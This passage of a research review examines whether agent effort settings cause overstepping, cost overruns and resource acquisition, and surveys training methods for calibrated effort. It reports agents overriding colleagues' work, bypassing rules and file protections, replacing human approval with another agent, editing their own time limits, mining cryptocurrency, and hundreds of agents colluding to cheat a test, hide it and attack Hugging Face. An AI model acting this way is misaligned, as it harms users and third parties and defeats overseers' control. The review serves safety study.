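Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives more examples, several from training. The model overwrote a colleague's committed bug fix without asking, reasoning that the commits weren't "real". It was told not to make "arbitrary" use of a certain Python command, but decided its own use wasn't arbitrary. It also added features nobody had requested. In simulated scenarios, it sometimes created another agent to approve its work in place of a person.

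Anthropic's tests nevertheless found less reckless tool use in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Most of the bad behaviour in those tests appeared only when another model was trying to provoke it. The system cards confirm that overstepping happens outside academic benchmarks, but a list of incidents can't show whether more effort would have prevented them or made them worse.

### Changing the effort setting

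Zhang and colleagues ran each task at both low and high effort. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. With 3,432 runs at each setting, the researchers would probably have detected an average effect larger than about two percentage points in either direction. For individual combinations of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 5.6, but none was statistically significant after they corrected for twelve comparisons.

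This is the best available evidence that a higher effort setting doesn't cause overstepping in general, but the design could have hidden some effects. Each run had a five-minute deadline, which limits how much extra work an agent can do at high effort. The scoring also counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it excluded any other unrequested actions that higher effort might cause.

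Gemini 3.8 Flash did show signs of working too hard. At high effort, it often kept exploring instead of finishing, and 22% of its runs hit the 35-step limit. In one task, the user wanted a sales target that was in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the computer's running processes, searched the user's home directory and opened a private finance file there, then ran out of steps before answering. In one harness, 4.9% of this model's high-effort runs overstepped without completing the task, compared with 1.5% of all runs in the study.

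#### Fixing bugs that are already fixed

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) studied a milder side effect in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 real bug reports, applied the official fix for each, and then asked agents to deal with the reports. The right response was to leave the program unchanged, except for any added tests or comments. Depending on the model, agents changed the program anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. When Sonnet 4.6 did so, it usually altered code unrelated to the reported bug.

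The researchers varied effort for one model, GPT-5.4 mini. It correctly left the program alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. They report that this trend is not significant (p = 0.083). But their test used only the order of the four rates, and even a perfect order of four can't give a p-value below 0.083. Each rate has a margin of error of about seven points, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit from more effort, no benefit or a slight harm. In the main experiment, the same model scored 60.5% at extra-high effort. The two runs at that setting therefore differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3 points between low and extra-high effort.

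Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. The table gives the share of cases in which each model correctly left the program alone.

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report by itself | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

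The instructions in the last two rows both tell the agent to check more, but only the last permits it to finish without making a change. According to a model that reviewed the logs, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs under either instruction. But it edited the program more often when it didn't have permission to stop, which suggests that recognising the bug was gone wasn't enough to make it stop.

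Permission to stop also made the agents more likely to leave real bugs unrepaired. In 150 other cases, the researchers applied a fix that didn't work, so the agent still had a bug to repair. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left these programs alone in 77.3% of cases when it had only the bug report, and in 93.6% when it had permission to stop. For Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. The instructions made both models more passive whether or not the program needed work, so the results don't show that the models' judgement improved. These bugs were probably harder than the original 200, since the researchers kept only those that a weaker model had failed to fix.

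#### Office work with a forbidden tool

In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol on 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices. The agent's goal was to complete every item in a queue, but the rules required it to set one item aside and forbade it to use an available tool that would complete that item. In 840 runs, half at low effort and half at max, neither model ever used the tool.

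The result is less informative about effort than 840 runs would suggest. In some versions, the agent could receive a message that using the forbidden tool would count towards its goal, but the message usually came after the agent had set the item aside. The agent received it in time to act on it in only 30 runs, 28 of them at max effort. The true rate of rule-breaking in that situation could be as high as 10% at max effort and, with only two runs, as high as 78% at low effort.

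Max effort also barely changed what the agents did. The typical run used a few hundred more reasoning tokens, but the median number of tool calls stayed at 16 for Terra and rose only from 16 to 17 for Sol. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether taking more actions leads to overstepping.

Because the rate was already zero at low effort, the experiment also could not show that more thought makes an agent safer. It could only show harm, and on short tasks with the rules written in the prompt, the highest setting did not by itself make these two models break the rules. The result is much weaker evidence about long tasks with unwritten limits, where most of the reported incidents occurred.

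### Harm done while the agent thinks

In all of these tests, the environment stays the same until the agent acts. But in *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models that can interpret images steer an agent through a simulated city, where pedestrians and vehicles kept moving while the model chose its next action. The researchers then raised each model's effort above its default setting on all 36 routes, with the streets at their most crowded.

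| Average per trip, unless stated | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions while thinking | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| Collisions while acting | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| All collisions | 40.7 | 62.0 |
| Trips that reached the destination | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Trips with no safety problem | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The whole increase came from collisions while the agent was thinking. The moves themselves became slightly safer, and some models travelled further per decision, but these gains were small compared with the added delay. Between medium and higher effort, Claude Fable's progress per decision rose from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, while its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds.

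This is the clearest case in which more effort caused more harm. As with Horvitz's breathless patient, thinking improved the decision, but the harm from the delay outweighed the improvement. At default effort, collisions fell from 40.7 to 3.3 per trip when the researchers stopped the clock during thinking. The instructions also differed between the two versions, so stopping the clock may not explain the whole drop. The collision counts probably also exaggerate the danger to people, since real pedestrians would tend to walk around a stationary machine.

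The result applies wherever other people keep changing the thing the agent is working on. For example, an agent that spends ten minutes planning an edit to a shared file may overwrite what a colleague wrote in the meantime. The result doesn't transfer directly to an agent that tidies folders, because a folder usually doesn't change while the agent thinks, and these collisions aren't overeager behavior.

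### Effort, misread scope or a push to act

The rate of overstepping did not rise with the effort setting in the largest test, and the rate of unneeded edits fell slightly in the bug-report test. These results count against too much effort as the main cause, since overstepping would then be more common at higher settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash's wandering searches suggest that effort contributes in some models, as does Sun and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for official fixes much more often at its highest setting, but neither result supports a general rule that agents overstep because of too much effort.

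If agents overstep because they misread the scope of a task, that would explain why clear limits work so well. Stating the limits lowered Claude Code's rate of overstepping with all three models that Qu and colleagues tested, and one project rule stopped two of Lim and Neo's three models from getting around file protections. Results on asking the user also fit this explanation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The link held after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort setting and type of task, but it may overstate the benefit of asking, because agents may ask most readily when a limit is easy to see.

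But misreading can't explain why an agent would state the limit correctly and still try to get around it, as Kimi K3 did in at least one audit. Nor does it explain why agents act differently from how they say an agent should act. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models short scenarios and asked whether an agent should carry out a proposed action or check with the user first. The models then did the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model checked with the user less often than it had said an agent should. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

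The models understood scope well when they were only judging actions. Their approval rate fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user hadn't requested the proposed action. They were stricter than the people who labelled the scenarios, whose approval fell by only 28 points. These results are consistent with a push to act that overrides this judgment once the agent has a task. However, the models didn't see the proposed action in the tool test, so some may have chosen a safer one that didn't require permission, which would explain part of the gap between their judgments and their actions.

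Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that this push comes from training. Coding agents learn largely from tasks that require a change to the code, so an agent that correctly does nothing rarely earns a reward. Moonshot gives a similar explanation for Kimi K3. This is plausible and would explain why agents edited programs after recognising that the bug was gone. A direct test would train two copies of a model on tasks that differ only in whether doing nothing is sometimes the right answer, but nobody in these studies ran one.

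The bug-report experiment can't distinguish a misread scope from a push to act. Telling an agent to "report that and don't make changes" should weaken a push to act by giving it an acceptable way to finish, but it should also correct a misreading by telling it what the user wants. Kimi K3's 13 audits are better evidence of a push to act, because the rule was explicit and in at least one audit the agent acknowledged it and still looked for a way around it. However, there were only 13 audits, all of one model in one situation.

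Agents may also overstep because they give too little weight to other people's losses, which more effort wouldn't correct. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that could foresee the harm and weighed it properly should have held back much more often when the action was harmful.

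The effort setting makes all these results harder to interpret because it changes how much an agent thinks, gathers information and acts, all at the same time. Suppose an agent at low effort takes 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of overstepping. At high effort it thinks more carefully, which halves the risk per step, but it also takes 40 steps. The chance that it oversteps at least once is 18% in both cases. An experiment that compared only the two settings would find no effect of effort, even though careful thought made each step safer, because the extra steps cancelled the benefit.

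Separating the effect of more thinking from the effect of more tool calls would require an experiment that varies each while holding the other fixed. The tasks would need to produce unrequested side effects often enough for the rate to rise or fall, and the experiment would have to record every change the agent made, not just those on a short list. Of the studies that varied effort, only the simulated-city study counted harm from thinking and harm from acting separately, and the two moved in opposite directions.

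## Acquiring resources and overrunning budgets

Using too much of what the user granted, such as tokens, paid searches or time, is a different harm from obtaining what nobody granted, such as another person's login, another team's computers or time beyond the agent's limit. An agent that puts in too much effort overuses its granted resources almost by definition. Omohundro and Bostrom's arguments suggest that too much effort also leads agents to obtain resources they weren't granted, but this needs separate evidence.

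Some cases fall between acquiring resources and overrunning a budget. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five oversized servers on its operator's cloud account without approval.

### Why bills grow faster than the work

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness sends it the whole history every time. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more. The first call then reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the third 14,000. After n steps, the total number of input tokens is:

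10,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2

| Steps | Tokens the steps added | Input tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 190,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 580,000 |
| 40 | 80,000 | 1,960,000 |
| 80 | 160,000 | 7,120,000 |

Doubling the number of steps in a long run nearly quadruples its cost. Most sellers discount text that the model has already processed, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. If reread tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, 80 steps cost about three times as much as 40, and rereading accounts for four-fifths of the 80-step bill.

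A loop therefore uses more tokens the later it occurs in a run. If this agent uses its last ten steps to retry a command that can't work, those steps take 1.59 million input tokens, more than eight times as many as its first ten. In the usual models of metareasoning, each computation uses a fixed amount of resources, but here the 80th call has 17 times as many input tokens as the first. A check worth running at the start may not be worth running at the end, even if it is just as likely to help.

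Sub-agents, which the main agent starts for parts of a task, multiply the number of calls, but each begins with a short history. If four sub-agents take 20 steps each, they use 2.32 million input tokens in total, a third of what one agent uses for 80 steps. If each needs 40 steps because it rereads what the others have read, the total is 7.84 million, slightly more than the single agent uses.

### How much the same task can cost

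*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured these bills by having eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempt 500 real software repairs four times each. On average, a repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code. The chats were about other problems, so the ratio shows how expensive it is to delegate a repair, not how much of the money the agent wastes. Rereading stored history was the largest item in Sonnet 4.5's bills at every stage of the work, even after the discount.

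Across four runs of the same repair task, the same model typically used about twice as many tokens in its longest run as in its shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The success rate rose modestly from the shortest run to the next shortest, then levelled off. In the long runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the comparison holds the task fixed, but a run may be long because it went wrong early.

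The models also used more tokens on the 100 repairs that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi K2. Users pay for failed runs too, so they often pay the most for runs that fix nothing. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably recognise tasks they are unable to solve. This fits the search experiments, in which agents kept searching after judging result after result useless.

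*BixBench3* (2026), a test of agents on research-sized biology tasks, also links loops to failure. Repetitive retries were 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as in all attempts, and stopping too early was 2.0 times as common. None of the 65 highest-scoring attempts contained a retry loop. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, running on without progress was among the failures that users had encountered most often, and it was the least studied.

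### Predicting the bill

An agent needs a rough estimate of the resources a task will take before it can judge whether the task is worth doing. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and then estimate how many tokens it would need, without attempting the repair. All eight models underestimated their token use, and the correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, so the best estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation.

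Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the repair, a practical example of the regress objection. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% on its estimate and did moderately well, so such heavy spending on estimates is avoidable.

Professional developers estimated how long each repair would take a person, but their estimates also predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour.

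*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the wording of a task description did not change how much an agent's bill varied from run to run. The descriptions ranged from the raw output of a failed test to a specification that included the fix, and the researchers ran each one several times at three effort settings. Clear instructions greatly reduced overstepping in several experiments, but they seem to be a poor way to control variation in spending. A hard limit in the harness caps spending even when predictions of the bill are poor, although it may cut off a run that was about to succeed.

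### Two companies that overspent

Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed project that used Claude to match information about authors with product listings. According to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026), which draws on internal discussions that the Financial Times reviewed, this was 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. That implies a budget of about $190,000, which would have run out in the third week if Amazon spent evenly over those five months.

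Two smaller projects at Amazon ran over budget by $541,000 and $134,000. The company objected that these were small, isolated examples that did not represent how its teams use AI. Its engineers are now working on automatic limits and live tracking of spending.

The Amazon case is good evidence of poor monitoring but weak evidence that an agent put in too much effort, because nothing in the accounts indicates that Claude chose to do more work than the project required. A program that sends a model millions of unnecessary requests can run up the same bill even if the model answers each one briefly.

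Uber's overrun had a different cause. The company gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and used up its 2026 budget for AI tools within four months, according to *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. By then, 95% of the engineers were using such tools every month, at $500 to $2,000 each. Huxiu attributes the failed forecast mainly to usage that had no upper limit, since every step of an engineer's work with the tools used more tokens. Uber later limited each employee to $1,500 a month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). By August, its costs were falling while its use of AI grew (Mills, 2026, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*), which suggests that the early work cost more than it needed to.

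### Who gains from a high default

A company that sells tokens usually also chooses the default effort setting. If it charges by the token, a higher default brings in more money, whether or not the extra work helps. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a task that the model solved at a low setting could cost the buyer several times as much at a high one.

A flat subscription reverses the incentive, because the seller pays for every extra token. Bai and colleagues note that subscriptions suit chatbots because most people use a limited and predictable amount, and that this assumption fails for agents. A seller with many heavy users on a flat fee would gain by setting the default effort too low, which would leave users with skipped checks instead of large bills.

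Charging by the token doesn't always make extra work profitable either. Landymore describes current token prices as effectively subsidised to attract customers. If a token's price is below what it costs to produce, the seller loses money on each one. Sellers also compete on benchmark scores, which tend to rise with effort, and on price, which encourages them to limit it. Some sellers also offer tools for controlling AI costs, including Amazon's cloud business, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*.

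Buyers have also encouraged waste. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Such rankings give employees a reason to choose the highest setting for every task. Amazon and Meta have since dropped their rankings.

These incentives don't prove that any seller has raised its defaults to increase bills. One could check this by comparing the same model's default on a flat subscription and on a service that charges by the token. A consistently higher default on the per-token service would be suspicious, though the two services' customers may also have different needs.

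### Obtaining what nobody granted

The evidence on resource acquisition is far more limited than the evidence on cost. Bai and colleagues alone collected about 16,000 runs on cost under controlled conditions. The best-known cases of acquisition are a handful of incidents, mostly described by the companies that built the agents, and none includes a comparison of the same agent at different levels of effort.

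In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported an early case involving its automated research system, the AI Scientist. When an experiment hit its time limit, the system tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Its goal was to complete the experiment, and it could change the file that contained the limit. The best explanation is that the limit was weak, because an agent that treats a time limit as one more faulty line of code will try to change it even if it isn't working especially hard.

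#### Alibaba's training machines

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes a more serious case. During training, the agent used some of the training machines to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had not been asked to do either, and its tasks did not require it. The team began investigating after a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the company's servers. They first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker, then matched the times of the alerts to episodes in which the agent was running code.

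The report calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that the agent took resources as a means to its goal, but that reading is doubtful. Omohundro's chess robot steals money because money helps it win, but cryptocurrency doesn't help an agent pass a programming test unless it can spend the proceeds on the task. The mining also diverted computing power from training, whereas an agent that was merely working too hard would have used the machines for its assigned work.

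A badly set goal may have contributed, since a reward based on passing tests doesn't penalise misusing a server. This would explain why training didn't discourage the mining, but not why the agent started it, which remains unclear. Weak limits made the mining possible, because code that was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment could reach other systems.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

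The largest case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, shared messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

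Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents could produce the proof of success that the test required. They then spent days trying to disguise how they had obtained it, because they expected the scoring program to check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the first method would have worked.

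This resembles Bostrom's paperclip case in one respect. The agents already had what they needed for a passing score, but they kept working and took other people's resources because they weren't sure it would count. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary with the same title, that other reasons included getting shared infrastructure or login details.

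In another respect, the agents don't fit the paperclip case. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent concerned only with its own score would normally avoid that risk unless it expected to fail anyway, and some of the agents that took it did believe the scoring program would disqualify them.

Excess effort is a more plausible cause here than in the other two cases. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. But without knowing how many agents ran on each model, we can't tell from those shares whether persistence made an agent more likely to join. The agents also got around limits on each agent's effort by working together. The one that set up the main channel passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget.

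The goal and the limits were also at fault. An agent with an impossible task could get a passing score only by cheating, and agents that were supposed to be separate shared a system that wasn't designed to keep them apart. Misreading the scope of their tasks explains little, because agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was out of scope. In experiments by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, coding agents wasted far less effort on blocked tasks when they could hand the problem to a person. A similar way to report an impossible task might have stopped some of the agents under investigation before they looked for a way to cheat, but the investigation didn't test this.

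METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, which was so much text that they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### Do models turn limited goals into unlimited ones?

Researchers have tried to test directly whether a model given a modest goal tends to pursue it without limit, because incidents can't show this. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put language models in simple simulations where more is not always better. In one, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or two quantities near a target, as a body keeps its temperature steady.

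Another simulation had two goals with no upper limit but diminishing returns, so balancing them was best. For example, if each goal is worth the square root of the effort put into it, splitting ten units equally gives a total of 4.5, while putting all ten into one goal gives 3.2.

The original experiments used two small models and ran each test ten times for 100 steps. With a single target, the models mostly stayed near it. With two goals, they often behaved sensibly for many steps and then drifted into maximising one while neglecting the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models hadn't simply become confused, because the failures consistently resembled those of a runaway optimiser.

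The result shows that a model can understand a limited goal and still fail to keep to it over a long run. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's paperclip argument, in which the agent is never wrong about its goal and only overdoes the checking. A model that pushes a quantity far past its target is failing at its goal rather than pursuing it too thoroughly.

Imitation could also produce the drift. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and one failure Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe is a model repeating its own earlier moves. If a few choices happen to rise, the model may keep raising them and look like a maximiser. Researchers could test this by giving the model a false history in which its choices had been falling. If the model then lowered them further, it would be copying a pattern, because a maximiser would raise them.

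*SimulCost* (2026) comes closer to Bostrom's case. Its models had to find settings that made a physics simulation accurate enough, and their instructions stated that every attempt used up some of their budget. Specialists who read the logs found that some models reached an acceptable result early and then kept looking for the best one. They also found models that accepted the first result that looked stable and missed a way to get it with less of the budget. The models in *SimulCost* could waste only their own budget, and those in *BioBlue* could not take resources from outside the simulation. Neither test can therefore show whether a model that overshoots its goal would also take resources it hasn't been granted.

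## Training agents to match effort to the task

Rewarding only correct answers does not train a model to stop early, because a correct answer earns the same reward after 100 tokens as after 10,000. To train calibrated effort, developers have to add a term to the reward that depends on how the model used its tokens, and their methods differ mainly in what that term measures.

### Rewarding what the reasoning adds

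De Sabbata and colleagues turn the value of computation (VOC) into a reward for a whole chain of reasoning:

reward = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ × l(z)

Here x is the question, y its correct answer, z the reasoning and l(z) its length in tokens. The two π terms are the probabilities that the model gives the correct answer with and without the reasoning, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.01 and 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is 1.39 − 1 = 0.39. If 100 tokens raise it from 90% to 99%, the reward is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90.

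An agent that follows the theory estimates the VOC before it computes, but this reward comes afterwards and requires the correct answer, so the trained model has to learn to anticipate the reward.

The training method is called expert iteration. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question. A program scores the chains and keeps those that beat the average for that question. The researchers fine-tune the original model on those chains and use the new version to write the next batch. They ran five rounds, with up to 4,096 questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

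The trained models wrote 35% to 42% fewer tokens than the same models prompted with worked examples. Compared with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any chain leading to a correct answer, they wrote 23% to 32% fewer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. To find out whether the models had learned to choose when to reason, De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could answer it without reasoning:

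| Model | Questions | Tokens after STaR | Tokens after VOC training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hard | 195 | 145 | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Easy | 128 | 72 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard | 202 | 139 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 129.5 | 89 | 31% |

The smaller model became more selective in its reasoning, but the larger one did not, and instead cut its reasoning by the same proportion everywhere.

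The selection step may explain this. The probability of answering correctly without reasoning is the same for all four chains on a question, so it cancels out when the program subtracts the average. The program therefore picks chains that are short and make the correct answer likely, without testing whether the model needed to reason. A model can learn to skip reasoning only if one of its four chains happens to be very short.

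### Obeying a stated length

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) lets the user set how long the model reasons. The prompt states a length, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for answering correctly and for keeping to that length. The user can then smoothly trade accuracy against compute. A 1.5-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o at equal reasoning lengths.

The method also works as one stage in training other models. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), developers added an instruction to think for at most N tokens, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. They trained the model for about 300 steps to match the stated length, then for about 100 steps to treat it as a maximum and use fewer tokens where possible.

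Even if a model keeps to a specified length, someone still has to choose that length. The model itself may choose poorly, since the models that Sun and colleagues tested could not reliably identify the lowest effort setting at which they would succeed.

### Rewarding progress

In 2025, Yuxiao Qu and others proposed meta-reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards steady progress. The method divides a chain of reasoning into segments and estimates how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to stop after each one. It rewards each segment by the change in that likelihood, in addition to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

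Suppose the likelihood starts at 30% and is 60%, 60% and 55% after each of three segments. The segments earn 0.30, 0 and −0.05. Rewarding only the final answer would treat all three alike, so a model that reached the right answer would learn to repeat the useless second segment as well as the first.

A system can also learn to predict the gain from one more step before taking it. *DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a program that controls simulated robots. The program predicts the results of many possible movements and can refine each prediction up to four times. During training, the researchers measured how much each refinement reduced the prediction error, and a small added component learned to predict whether the next refinement would help.

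Refining every result four times never beat refining it once. With the learned rule, the program averaged between 1.00 and 1.26 refinements and matched or beat the best fixed number on all five tasks. Most of the extra refinements came while the robot was touching an object, when a small error could change which movement looked best. The gains were small. The largest, from 74.0% to 77.3%, was five more successes in 150 attempts. The researchers also tried several stopping thresholds and reported the best one.

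Reducing prediction error doesn't always help. Jin and colleagues prove that a refinement can't change which plans the program keeps if it changes every plan's score by less than half the gap between the worst plan kept and the best one rejected. If those two plans score 5.0 and 5.6, changes smaller than 0.3 can't affect the next decision, however much they improve the prediction.

### Sharing one budget among several problems

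In the exams by Fan and colleagues, models spent their shared budget roughly in the order the questions appeared. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to spend such a budget better. Before each problem, the model either predicts whether a solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or decides to skip the problem.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, each labelled with the number of tokens it took. They labelled a problem as one to skip if every attempt at it failed. They then used reinforcement learning on sets of three problems with a total budget of 1,024 tokens. The model earned one point for a problem only if it answered correctly and had correctly predicted the length of its answer.

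The table gives average scores out of 3. It includes a version trained by reinforcement learning for correct answers alone, without length predictions. It also includes DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 685 billion parameters that was not trained for this task.

| Order of problems | Token budget | Small model, untrained | Correct answers only | Full method | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1,024 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
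| Mixed | 512 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Hard first | 1,024 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Hard first | 512 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has far more mathematical knowledge than the small trained model. It scored 1.85 with 1,024 tokens and the easy problems first, compared with 1.15 for the small model. When the hard problems came first, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by more than half, while the small model's score hardly fell.

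Most of the improvement at 1,024 tokens came from training under a hard limit. Predicting lengths helped only when the budget was cut to 512 tokens, a limit the model had not been trained on.

This reward trains a model to divide a token budget among problems, but not to leave any of it unused. Skipping a problem earns nothing and only saves tokens for later problems. Leftover tokens have no value, so the last problem is always worth attempting, however hopeless it looks. Every problem in the main tests was also worth one point, so the tests don't show whether the model would favour more valuable problems.

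### Learning when to plan

An agent also has to decide when to stop acting and make a new plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of planning as the expected improvement over continuing with the old plan:

planning advantage = E[ V(new plan) − V(old plan) ]

V is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. Planning is worthwhile if this advantage outweighs the tokens used, the delay and the instability from changing plans too often.

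The researchers first prompted Llama-3.3-70B to plan at fixed intervals in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network. In both settings, the agent did best when it planned every few steps. In the network, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often. Agents told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never.

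Training worked better than instructions. Llama-3.3-70B played 1,024 games of Crafter, making a new plan every 2 to 12 steps, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the smaller model for achievements in the game, minus a penalty for each token of planning. The trained agent did better than one that had gone through the same two stages without plans. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen useful plans if the model sometimes makes them, and without the imitation stage, an agent that was allowed to plan did worse than one that never planned.

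The trained 8B agent scored 0.387 in the game, slightly more than the untrained 70B model's 0.379, and generated 85% fewer tokens. The comparison favours the 8B agent because it had been trained on the game. A higher penalty per token made the agent plan less often and write shorter plans, without greatly lowering its score.

#### Pricing tool calls

De Sabbata and colleagues say that extending their reward to agents would require a penalty for tool use. The simplest penalty would be a fixed amount for each call, but this would be wrong in two ways.

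Each call processes the growing history again, so late calls use far more input tokens than early ones. A fixed penalty per call would be too large for early calls or too small for late ones. Basing the penalty on the number of tokens each call processes would correct this.

A fixed penalty per call is also the same for listing a folder as for deleting a file. To distinguish them, the penalty has to account for the call's effects.

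### Controllers outside the model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and have another program manage its effort. Wen and colleagues trained a controller with 4 billion parameters that reads a model's reasoning as it develops. At the end of a paragraph, the controller can let the model continue or insert a short instruction to be more concise, skip unneeded steps or finish. Its reward is:

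- −1 for a wrong answer, whatever its length
- 1 + 0.5 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min) for a correct one

L is the length of the attempt, and L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their rewards are 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A wrong answer after 200 tokens gets −1, so the controller can't gain by ending the reasoning early and getting the answer wrong.

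The bonus depends only on how attempts compare with each other. If the three correct attempts took 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010 tokens, the shortest would still earn half a point more than the longest. The reward therefore still favours shorter reasoning even when the savings are trivial.

On the model it was trained with, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the controller raised average accuracy on four tests from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut the number of tokens by 47.3%. Training also made the controller intervene less on the hardest mathematics problems, where it went from directing the model to be more concise at 86.9% of its decisions to letting the model continue at 77.2% of them.

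Large general-purpose models were worse controllers than the trained one. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, while the trained controller raised it to 88.0%. The result also depends heavily on the size of the bonus. When Wen and colleagues doubled it, accuracy fell by 5 to 26 percentage points on five tests.

#### Getting an agent to do more

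Other agents stop too soon. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a Meta-Reasoning Agent, in which a controller assigns work to other model calls or coding agents. Before each assignment, the controller summarises progress, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and decides what information to pass on. The researchers prompted the controller to do this without training it, and compared it with a simpler one that used the same workers but chose each action in a single call, based on the whole history.

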